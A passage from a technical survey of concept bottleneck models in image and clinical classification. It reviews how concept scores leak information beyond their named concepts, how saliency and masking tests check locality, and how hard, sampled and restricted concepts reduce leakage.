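Suppose (with invented numbers) that the vector for "red bill" is (2, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 1) when it is absent, and that $\hat{p}_i = 0.1$. Then $f$ receives the mixture (0.2, 0.9). If a person can see that the bill is red, she sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1, and $f$ receives (2, 0) instead. During training, the researchers made such corrections at random for a quarter of the concept values so that $f$ would learn to respond to them.

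The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The researchers call a CBM with hard concepts "Boolean" and one with soft concepts "fuzzy".

| Task | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Concept embeddings | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 67.11 | 72.98 | 77.11 | 73.41 |
| Faces, 256 classes | 24.23 | 25.07 | 30.63 | 26.80 |
| Two arrows (artificial) | 48.00 | 48.17 | 97.13 | 97.57 |

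In the artificial task, the label is whether two arrows point within 90 degrees of each other, while each concept records only whether one arrow points within 90 degrees of a fixed direction. Models with one number per concept did no better than guessing. In the face task, eight yes-or-no attributes determine the class, and the models had labels for only six of them.

All the concept-based models had similar concept accuracy, so the embeddings' advantage must come from information in the vectors beyond whether each concept is present. On the bird dataset, each vector has 16 numbers, so $f$ gets 1,792 numbers while a person sees 112 probabilities. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", photographs with and without the concept formed two groups, and within each group birds of the same species lay close together. They consider this a richer representation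 of the concept. It also means the vector contains information about the species that the displayed probability doesn't show.

### Similarity between a picture and a phrase

A vision-language model such as CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which its developers trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. With such a model, defining a concept takes only a phrase and no labelled examples. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the score of picture $x$ for phrase $t$ as

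$$c = \frac{E_{\text{text}}(t) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where the $E$s are the two networks' vectors, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are here the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the training data. If the dot product for "red bill" is 0.27, with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the concept value is 2.5. The picture is unusually similar to the phrase, but nothing in the formula says how similar it must be for the bill to count as red. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that the raw CLIP score struggles even to detect whether a concept is present.

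The phrase is readable, but it may have no effect on the prediction. Many of these systems compute the concept values from image features $v$ with one matrix, $W_c$, and the label scores from the concept values with another, $W_f$. The two steps are equivalent to a single matrix:

$$W_f W_c\, v = W v.$$

A model with enough concepts can therefore classify from the features themselves, whatever the phrases are, as with the random coefficients that Schmalwasser and colleagues tried. Tapli and colleagues got more than 85% accuracy on a set of 100 kinds of object using random strings such as "yeoxs" as the concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. To address this, they put a nonlinear step between the features and the concepts so that the matrices no longer merge.

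### Questions that a language model answers

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) defines each concept as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the note mention the patient having social support?" A language model answers the question about a clinical note or picture with 1 or 0. Occasionally the answer is unclear, and the model may give a probability instead. A logistic regression then predicts the outcome from the answers.

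The algorithm also searches for good questions. It starts with a handful (four to ten in the bird experiments) and tries to replace one at a time. Using half of the data, it finds which short descriptions of the records would best improve the predictions, and a language model turns these into candidate questions. The other half of the data decides whether a candidate replaces the old question. In the basic version, the probability of replacement is

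$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{outcomes in the other half} \mid \text{new question})}{P(\text{outcomes in the other half} \mid \text{old question})}\right).$$

A question that makes those outcomes more probable always gets in, and one that makes them half as probable gets in half the time.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 37 tasks, each involving telling apart the species in one bird family. The questions gave an average accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 65.8% for a CBM with human-annotated attributes and 66.4% for an ordinary image network. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the three accuracies are roughly equal. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

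Nobody has to approve the concepts, unlike in the method of Lage and Doshi-Velez. But training $f$ cannot change the answers, so it cannot make them depart from a question's wording to suit the task. A language model can also use context that a list of codes leaves out. If a note says that lorazepam was given for a seizure, the model can answer no to a question about anxiety.

However, the wording is less definite than it appears. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues generated outcomes from five known questions, one of them about smoking. The algorithm found smoking, but in many variants that could not be distinguished using the data, so which one a reader sees is partly chance. The rule for answering is also hidden in the language model's weights. When asked whether a picture of a dog wearing rainbow wings showed vibrant feathers, the model answered 0.5 and explained that the colors were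 vibrant but the wings had no feathers. The explanation helps a person notice an odd case, but it is more output from the same network and may not describe how the network arrived at 0.5.

### Agreement with labelled examples

Nobody can read these rules, so a person has to test them by looking at the network's outputs. The usual test is concept accuracy, but on the CUB bird photographs it is a weaker test than it appears to be. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compared the majority-vote labels with what the annotator recorded for each photograph and found that they agree in only about 82% of cases. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but often the photograph doesn't show the relevant part of the bird.

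A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on concept accuracy. The CBM and the concept embedding model in the audit both scored about 95%. They could do this only by predicting attributes typical of the species even when those attributes were not visible. A model that recognized the species and looked up its attributes in a table would score 100%.

More elaborate measures have the same problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues group photographs by their concept vectors and check whether the photographs in each group share the same label. On the bird photographs, a network with no concept training scored 82.1 out of 100, about the same as the Boolean CBM (81.2) and the fuzzy CBM (80.8). They suspect this is because some attributes occur only in certain species, so grouping birds by species also groups them by attribute.

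Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, state the general point as a theorem. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values are clues to another concept, such as tail color. Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of the images and, when present, indicates the right tail color with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. Then some rule predicts tail color from the clues alone with an error of at most

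$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, assuming the clues occur independently. With five clues, each present in half of the photographs and right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. A model could therefore be 92% accurate on tail color without using any pixels of the tail. Concept accuracy measures only whether the answer is right, and when concepts occur together, a model can reach the right answer from many kinds of evidence.

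### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for individual concepts, mainly with a method called Integrated Gradients. It starts from an uninformative image $x'$ (here random noise), blends it gradually into the photograph $x$, and adds up how strongly each pixel $i$ affects the concept score $g_j$ along the way:

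$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

They used photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg color". Independent training, which does not use the species labels to train $g$, did not help.

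They also trained separate knee x-ray models with just one concept each. The jointly trained models had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 when predicting from the radiologists' true value of the same concept. A model's concept score can give a lower error than the true value only if it contains other information too. On the birds, they measured how much each concept mattered to the species prediction and compared this with the same measurement in a model that used the true concepts. The agreement ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training.

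The maps are only a handful of examples, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs. But later work reached similar conclusions. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps, and that models could predict an attribute of a part even when the part was not visible. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a score for this inspection, based on whether the region behind each concept contains the annotated body part. The CUB audit covered standard CBMs built on eight image networks, and most concepts failed this kind of test in every one.

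### Changing or hiding parts of the picture

A more direct test is to change the picture and see whether the concept score changes. Raman and colleagues call the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine a concept its local region. A model respects locality if changes outside the region leave the score alone. Their strictest measure, locality leakage, searches for the most damaging change outside the region:

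$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|,$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts and $x'$ must match $x$ inside the region of concept $j$.

The first test used artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so looking at one could not help a model predict another. Every model reached perfect concept accuracy, but leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Changes elsewhere in the image could therefore almost completely reverse a concept score. Training against such changes did not bring leakage below 0.6.

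These worst-case changes may never occur in practice, so Raman and colleagues also blacked out parts of real pictures to compare hiding the part a concept describes with hiding an unrelated part. The table shows the average change in the concept score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the bird pictures and for photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls. A label-free CBM gets its concepts from a language model and a vision-language model instead of human labels, and a probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a distribution over vectors.

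| Model | Birds: concept's own part hidden | Birds: unrelated part hidden | Scenes: concept's own object hidden | Scenes: unrelated object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

If the score for tail color depended on the tail, hiding the tail would change the score much more than hiding another part. On the bird images, the two changes are almost the same for every model. Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embeddings and probabilistic CBMs may ease the problem, since both had lower leakage on the artificial images. The masking results give little support to this, because hiding any part, even the relevant one, hardly changes the scores of these two kinds of model.

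A person who reads "black tail" will assume that the photograph shows one, even if the model inferred the color of a hidden tail from the species. Birdwatchers make the same inference, and it improves the model's accuracy on the majority-vote labels. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more consistent between images with the same concept value, presumably because the other concepts became less reliable clues.

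Newer models still have this problem. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also tests models by deleting a concept's region, and the CUB audit cites a finding that label-free CBMs keep 87–90% of their concept score after such a deletion. In the audit's own test on a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the species prediction depended on evidence that barely changed the displayed concept scores.

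### Tying concepts to places

Ordinary training does not tie a concept to a particular area of the image, as Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*. Some researchers have built this tie into the network. One model in the CUB audit computes each concept score from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, so a person can trace the score to an exact place in the image. This restriction lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%.

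The patch was often in the wrong place. With majority-vote labels, it lay near the right part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, and all birds of a species share these labels, so the model can use the head to predict the labels for every other part. When the researchers trained the model on labels for each photograph instead, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

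Ramachandram assigns each attribute to one of 12 body parts or to the whole bird. The network makes a separate summary of the image for each part, and the "wing color" score can use only the wing summary. This doesn't ensure that the wing summary comes from the wing. Without training on marked part positions, the image patch with the most influence on a summary was at the right body part in 8.0% of cases. Training on the marked positions raised this to 70.4%, and marking only about 27 photographs raised it to 52.8%. Species accuracy was 86.4% without the marks, 88.5% with about 27 marked photographs and 88.9% with all of them, so a person can tell almost nothing from accuracy about whether the model used the right part.

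An error in such a model can also show a person which step failed. For one photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the model got three concepts wrong with at least 97% confidence, although the summaries came from the right places, so it found the parts but misjudged them. A well-placed map still does not prove that the evidence came from the wing. According to the CUB audit, the features that a deep network computes for a location need not correspond to the same location in the photograph, so the patch at the wing may also carry information from the head. Hiding the wing and measuring the change in the score would directly test whether the model used it.

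## How does a concept score carry information beyond the concept?

An animal either has a tail or doesn't, but a soft concept score for "tail" can take any value between 0 and 1. A person would read both 0.94 and 0.96 as "yes". The label predictor receives the exact score, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.96 can give it information unrelated to tails.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain this with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true values of these two concepts can't separate them. But a network that recognizes the animal may score fur slightly higher than tail on cats and slightly lower on dogs. With invented numbers:

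| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

Suppose the label predictor computes the probability of a cat as $\sigma(200 \times (\text{fur} - \text{tail}))$. That gives $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, for the cat and $\sigma(-4)$, or 2%, for the dog.

Joint training encourages this distortion. Suppose an undistorted model scores both concepts 0.95 on both photographs. Its concept error, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each right answer, is 0.1026 per photograph. The distorted scores raise this only to 0.1027, while the label error falls from 0.693 (the value for a coin flip) to 0.018. In the formula for joint training, $\lambda$ would have to be about 6,000 before the distortion raised the total error. Concept accuracy doesn't change, because every score is still well above 0.5.

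The distortion shows up when a person intervenes. Suppose she sees that the dog has fur and raises its fur score from 0.94 to 1. The fur score minus the tail score is now 0.04, and the model gives "cat" a probability above 99.9%. The value she entered was correct, but it overwrote the small difference that the label predictor used.

### Distance from a decision boundary

In this example, the scores become distorted because training rewards label accuracy. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that scores can leak even when $g$ is trained without the labels. Their explanation is geometric. The simplest concept classifier separates "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary, $w^\top x + b = 0$, and gives the probability

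$$\hat{c} = \sigma(w^\top x + b) = \sigma(\lVert w \rVert\, d(x)),$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the boundary, counted as positive on the "yes" side. Each distance has its own probability, so the score records how far the input lies from the boundary as well as which side it is on. A second concept adds the distance from a second boundary. Two such distances are usually enough to locate a point on a flat map, and a handful of concept scores can preserve much of the layout of the data in the same way. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so this holds only roughly for its scores.

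Mahinpei and colleagues first demonstrated this on artificial data with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, compared with about 60% for always guessing the more common label. The concept scores predicted it with 95.9% accuracy, even though the highest score pointed to the wrong concept in 13% of cases. When the researchers plotted the scores, the points were arranged almost as they were in the original data, so the label predictor was in effect using the original features. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 distorted this arrangement more and lowered the accuracy to 89.5%. How useful the concepts appear therefore depends partly on a technical choice about the network's output.

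In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts that could not help with the task. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers left all 4s and 5s out of the data, so both concepts were false for every image, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. A model given the true concept values could therefore be right only 50% of the time. The researchers trained $g$ on the concepts first and then trained $f$ on $g$'s scores. The resulting model was right 69% of the time.

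The extra information came from the layout of the data. An image's position along the direction in which the images vary most predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" score correlated with this position at −0.72, and the "is a 5" score at −0.67. The scores the network learned varied with the layout of the data, even though it could have fitted these concept labels by giving every image the same low score. Concepts defined by random cuts through the data leaked information in the same way.

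### A missing concept

Leakage can also make up for a concept the model lacks. For another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent random numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The three concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is "yes" if at least two are. The model receives only seven scrambled functions of the numbers as input.

The researchers jointly trained a model with concepts for $x$ and $y$ but none for $z$. Half of the time, $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, which determines the label. In the other half, the label depends on $z$, so a predictor given only the true signs of $x$ and $y$ can do no better than chance. Its overall accuracy can't exceed 75%, and its AUROC was 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so the two scores named after $x$ and $y$ must have carried information about $z$.

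The researchers measured how well each unit's score predicts each of the three concepts. The table gives the AUROC values for the unit named after $x$. If this unit's score carried information only about $x$, the values would be 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Concepts in training | Predicts sign of $x$ | Predicts sign of $y$ | Predicts sign of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ and $z$ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
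| $x$ and $y$ | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| $x$ and $y$, plus a spare unit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Some leakage occurs even when the model has all three concepts. Leakage is greatest when $z$ is missing, and the unit then also represents its own concept slightly less well.

The spare unit in the last row had no concept label and was meant to pick up $z$, so that the named units would not carry information about it. Over repeated runs, it predicted the sign of $z$ with an average AUROC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reliably capture the missing concept. This may understate what the unit captured. An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means that the unit encodes the concept with the sign reversed, and without a label, nothing fixes which sign it uses. The large spread may come partly from differences in sign between runs. But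 the named units still carried information about $z$, so the spare unit did not solve the problem.

The researchers also tested concept whitening, which aligns each concept with one dimension of the network's internal representation and removes correlations between the dimensions. The task was to tell whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". A separate network could predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

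One reason a concept score can carry extra information is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 has no correlation with its square, yet it determines the square completely. Another reason is that each "dimension" in this network is a whole map of activations, while the usual test of purity uses only one summary number per map. This network's final layer receives only the average of each map, so it can't use everything that the separate network found.

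### Leakage about the label and leakage about other concepts

These experiments involve two kinds of leakage. In the digit task, the scores carry extra information about the label. In the first row of the table, the score for $x$ carries information about $y$, which is another concept. Espinosa Zarlenga defines both with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept score $\hat{c}_i$ leaks information about the label, or about another concept $c_j$, if

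$$I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j).$$

A concept score leaks only the information it carries beyond what the true concept carries. Anxiety and addiction may really occur together, so an anxiety score that predicts addiction only as well as true anxiety does is not leaking. In the cat-and-dog example, whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog is one bit of information. The score for "fur" leaks that whole bit, because 0.96 always means a cat, while the true value of "fur" doesn't help tell the two animals apart.

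Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead look at the whole set of concepts at once. They measure what the scores add for someone who already knows every true concept value:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the task with three numbers, the true signs of $x$ and $y$ leave half a bit of uncertainty on average, and the leaked information removes nearly all of it.

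The two definitions can give different results. In the CUB bird photographs, each species has its own combination of majority-vote labels, so the true concepts together identify the species, and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero for every model. But a single score, such as the one for wing color, can still reveal much more about the species than the true wing color would.

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage about the label generally mattered more than leakage between concepts, judged by how badly a model responds to interventions. Leakage between concepts can help a model correct its mistakes, because if it gets one concept wrong, the scores for the others still carry some of the missing information. This makes the model's label predictions more accurate but harder for a person to trace to one concept.

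### What increases leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. A unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. They propose adding a penalty for any information about the input beyond the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit's value towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, which leaves less room for small differences in the value to carry other information.

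Without such a penalty, the amount of leakage depends heavily on how the model is trained. The one-concept knee x-ray models that predicted better than the true concept were jointly trained. Most of that advantage disappeared when Margeloiu and colleagues used independent or sequential training instead. Averaged over the ten concepts, the typical error was 0.69 from the true concept, 0.68 with independent training, 0.64 with sequential training, and 0.47 with joint training. The small advantage of sequential training over the true concept fits the finding that leakage doesn't require joint training.

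*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* found a similar effect of joint training in the bird model that computes each concept score from one small patch. A simple classifier identified the species from the concept scores alone in 43% of cases when the model had trained only on concepts, and in 55% after joint training. Joint training also lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. But when the network used the whole image, the classifier identified the species in 72% of cases without joint training. On these photographs, how much of the image $g$ uses matters even more than whether it trains on the labels.

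With joint training, leakage also depends on $\lambda$, the weight on getting the concepts right. Havasi and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the task is to predict a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". The table gives percentages. A case counts as correct on concepts only if the model gets all of its concepts right, a much stricter measure than the usual concept accuracy.

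| $\lambda$ | Patients: all concepts right | Patients: label right | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |

At the lowest setting, the bird model almost never predicts every concept correctly, yet it predicts the correct species in 82% of cases.

Parisini and colleagues found that raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but that leakage levelled off above zero. At very high values, training often failed. On a version of the three-number task, only three of five runs reached 90% label accuracy when $\lambda$ was 10 or more. On one image task, leakage rose again.

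They also removed some of the concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of $\lambda$ to test the effect of an incomplete concept set. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Real concept sets are often incomplete, sometimes in ways that aren't visible in the labels. When classifiers in the CUB audit received the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph, instead of the majority-vote labels, the best one identified only 37.5% of the species. A model that does much better must be using evidence that these attributes don't record. Not all of this is necessarily harmful leakage, since the annotations are noisy and a yes-or-no label can't express that a bill is only slightly curved.

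A representation leaves more room for leakage when it can hold more information than a yes-or-no concept requires. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, models that passed on unbounded scores leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, and a high $\lambda$ did less to prevent it. On the three-number task, one model of each kind had nearly the same concept accuracy (over 99%) and label accuracy (99%). When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with probabilities did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the model with unbounded scores fell 30 percentage points short.

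Concept embeddings can carry even more extra information, because each concept is a vector. Parisini and colleagues note that embedding models on the bird data keep essentially the same species accuracy after losing up to 90% of their concepts. Stronger concept supervision removes leaked information from the displayed probabilities, but the vectors that $f$ uses then carry more information about other concepts. Based on a single training run, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found about twice as much of both kinds of leakage in an embedding model as in an ordinary CBM.

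A label predictor that is too simple can also cause leakage. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of two zeros and ones can express this rule with a single threshold, but a weighted sum of distorted scores can:

| Concepts present | Score for first | Score for second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
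| Second only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

A threshold of 1.25 on the sum now gives the right label every time. All of these invented scores are on the correct side of 0.5, but each also depends on the other concept. Parisini and colleagues tested models with linear label predictors and found higher leakage on a nonlinear task than on a linear one in seven of nine comparisons. This is awkward for interpretability because researchers choose linear label predictors so that people can read the weights.

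### Reading the weights

Because of leakage, a large weight on a concept in a concept-based model doesn't necessarily mean that the concept predicts the label, though that is the most natural inference. In the digit task, "is a 4" was false for every image, so it had no association with odd or even, yet its score helped to predict the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example in which a model's score for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease. The score could do this even if tremors and Parkinson's were not associated in the data, because it could carry information about some other symptom.

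The relative sizes of weights can mislead as well. In the concept whitening experiment, "is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for whether a digit is less than 4, but their dimensions had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. If the anxiety concept in the patient example were a soft score from a neural network, a weight of 0.8 would describe the effect of the score, so a clinician couldn't conclude that anxiety itself multiplies the odds of an antipsychotic by 2.2.

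Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage need not spoil the weights. His example is a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 spare units, trained with an extra penalty for label errors that remain when the true concepts are put in. It identified 73% of the birds correctly, versus 48% for an independently trained model limited to the 22 concepts. He listed the five largest weights for each species in both models, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. The average was 4.45 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point, and 2.01 for the independent model and a leaky model trained without the penalty.

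This is good evidence that spare units can work better than they did for Mahinpei and colleagues, if training also makes the model use the true concepts. The two models rank the named concepts similarly, but a reader still can't tell what the 500 unnamed units contribute to a given prediction. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty reduces the harm from correcting all the concepts but doesn't reliably prevent harm when a person corrects only some of them, especially if the concept set is incomplete.

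Fitting a label predictor to the true concept values tests more directly whether the concepts predict the label. Parisini and colleagues recommend doing this before training the full model. If the predictor does poorly however flexible it is, the concepts are probably incomplete. This check requires concept labels, so it can't be used with most systems that define a concept by a phrase alone.

A large gap between the soft scores and the true values can also suggest how to improve the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues imagine a shop where acidic grapefruit and small apples sell well. About half of all grapefruit and apples sell, so the concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict which fruit sells. Someone who knows the fruit trade could replace them with "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple", which predict sales perfectly.

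## Does rounding concepts to yes or no remove the extra information?

Rounding removes the extra information in the cat-and-dog example. The network scored fur 0.96 and tail 0.94 on the cat, and fur 0.94 and tail 0.96 on the dog. If the model rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, the label predictor receives (1, 1) for both animals and can only guess which one it is. When a person confirms that the dog has fur, nothing changes, because the value is already 1.

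A hard CBM, as Parisini and colleagues define it, combines this rounding with independent training, in which $f$ learns from the true concept values.

Independent training matters because a wrong yes-or-no value can still carry hidden information. A jointly trained $g$ could output "no tail" for every dog and "tail" for every cat, which would separate the two perfectly even after rounding. Anyone who measured concept accuracy would notice the errors on dogs, whereas a soft score can carry the same information without a visible error.

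### Rounding once or averaging many samples

Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to keep the uncertainty without the leakage. They used artificial datasets of points on a plane and repeated the odd-or-even experiment in which the digits that define the concepts never appear. The table shows label accuracy in percent.

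| Dataset | Soft scores | Rounded once | Average of rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label | 85.6 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Odd or even digits, concepts always false | 67.3 | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| One label only where the concept is ambiguous | 99.7 | 51.9 | 95.2 |

In the first two datasets, the concepts can't help predict the label, so accuracy well above 50% is due to leakage, and rounding removes it. In the third, all the points with one of the two labels lie where nobody could tell whether the concept applies. A model can use its uncertainty about the concept to predict the label, but rounding the concept value hides that uncertainty.

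The last column uses Monte Carlo dropout. The concept network processes each input many times, with a different random selection of its units switched off each time. The model rounds each result and then averages them, so if 7 of 10 runs give "yes", $f$ receives 0.7. When the researchers averaged the scores without rounding them first, accuracy on the first dataset rose back to 83.7%, so the order of the steps matters.

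The 95.2% is free of leakage under some definitions but not others. Lockhart and colleagues count it as a legitimate use of uncertainty. But the concept's yes-or-no value barely helps predict the label in this dataset, so the averaged score does leak under the information-based definitions.

Havasi and colleagues take the average at a later step. Their hard CBM treats the outputs of $g$ as probabilities, draws 200 sets of zeros and ones from them, runs $f$ on each set and averages the predictions. This approximates

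$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x),$$

where the sum covers every combination of concept values. For the cat, the draw "fur and tail" has a probability of 0.96 × 0.94, or about 90%. "Fur but no tail" has 5.8% and "tail but no fur" 3.8%, and for the dog these last two are swapped. Suppose $f$ treats fur without a tail as certain proof of a cat, and a tail without fur as certain proof of a dog. The averaged probability of "cat" is then 51% for the cat and 49% for the dog, compared with 98% and 2% when $f$ received the raw scores.

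Sampling therefore reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because a program that reports only the more probable label would still get both animals right. Independent training removes the remaining incentive to leak, because every cat and dog in the training data has both fur and a tail, so $f$ has no examples from which to learn to connect a missing tail with cats.

### Random yes-or-no concepts

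Parisini and colleagues state that hard CBMs have no leakage by definition, and the leakage scores they measured for these models did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset. Mahinpei and colleagues seem to contradict this, warning that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take, because even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can predict a label.

Their evidence comes from images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task is again to tell odd from even. To make a random concept, they gave every pixel a random weight, added up the weighted brightness of the image, and checked whether the total fell below a random threshold. The table shows label accuracy on new images, averaged over 10 runs. Guessing would give 50%, and a network that sees the pixels reaches 99%.

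| Number of random concepts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values | 55.76% | 65.31% | 72.19% | 73.29% | 78.18% | 78.27% |
| Soft scores | 59.16% | 71.57% | 80.62% | 82.69% | 89.68% | 92.39% |

The two claims are compatible because the label predictor in the "hard" row received the true answer to each random question rather than a network's rounded guess. A true answer can't leak because it carries no information beyond itself, but these answers are still informative about the digit. A hard CBM built on the 100 random concepts could therefore have no leakage and still predict well above chance, while its explanations would mean nothing to a person.

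*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses "leakage" both for concept values that carry extra information and for predictions that exploit irrelevant concepts. Its measure covers only part of this. The measure is the model's label accuracy minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts, with negative results counted as zero. By that measure, the hard random concepts have no leakage either.

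Irrelevant concepts can predict a label because $k$ yes-or-no values can separate up to $2^k$ groups. Two values could identify all four digits if the cutoffs were in the right places. Each value is a correct answer to its own question, and only the combination reveals the label. Eight values could be enough for 200 bird species, since $2^8 = 256$, and the usual bird models have 112 values.

Accuracy with hard values levels off at 78%, far below what 100 values could achieve in principle. One likely reason is that the random pixel weights all lie between 0 and 1. Each total then mostly measures how much ink the digit uses, so the 100 questions overlap heavily. Soft scores can preserve small differences between the totals, which is consistent with their accuracy continuing to improve.

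The survey by Sinha and Zhang cites Mahinpei and colleagues for the claim that hard concepts cause significantly more leakage than soft ones. But the table shows less leakage with hard concepts for every number of concepts.

### Limiting which concepts a label can use

One way to stop a label predictor from building a code out of irrelevant concepts is to keep those concepts away from it. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for five visible parts of each class and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed beak". A fixed table of zeros and ones records which concepts belong to each class, and a class's score is the sum of its own concepts' values. The model therefore has no weights that a label predictor could use to learn a code. On the bird photographs, it was 85.98% accurate, compared with 86.41%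 for a classifier on the underlying image features.

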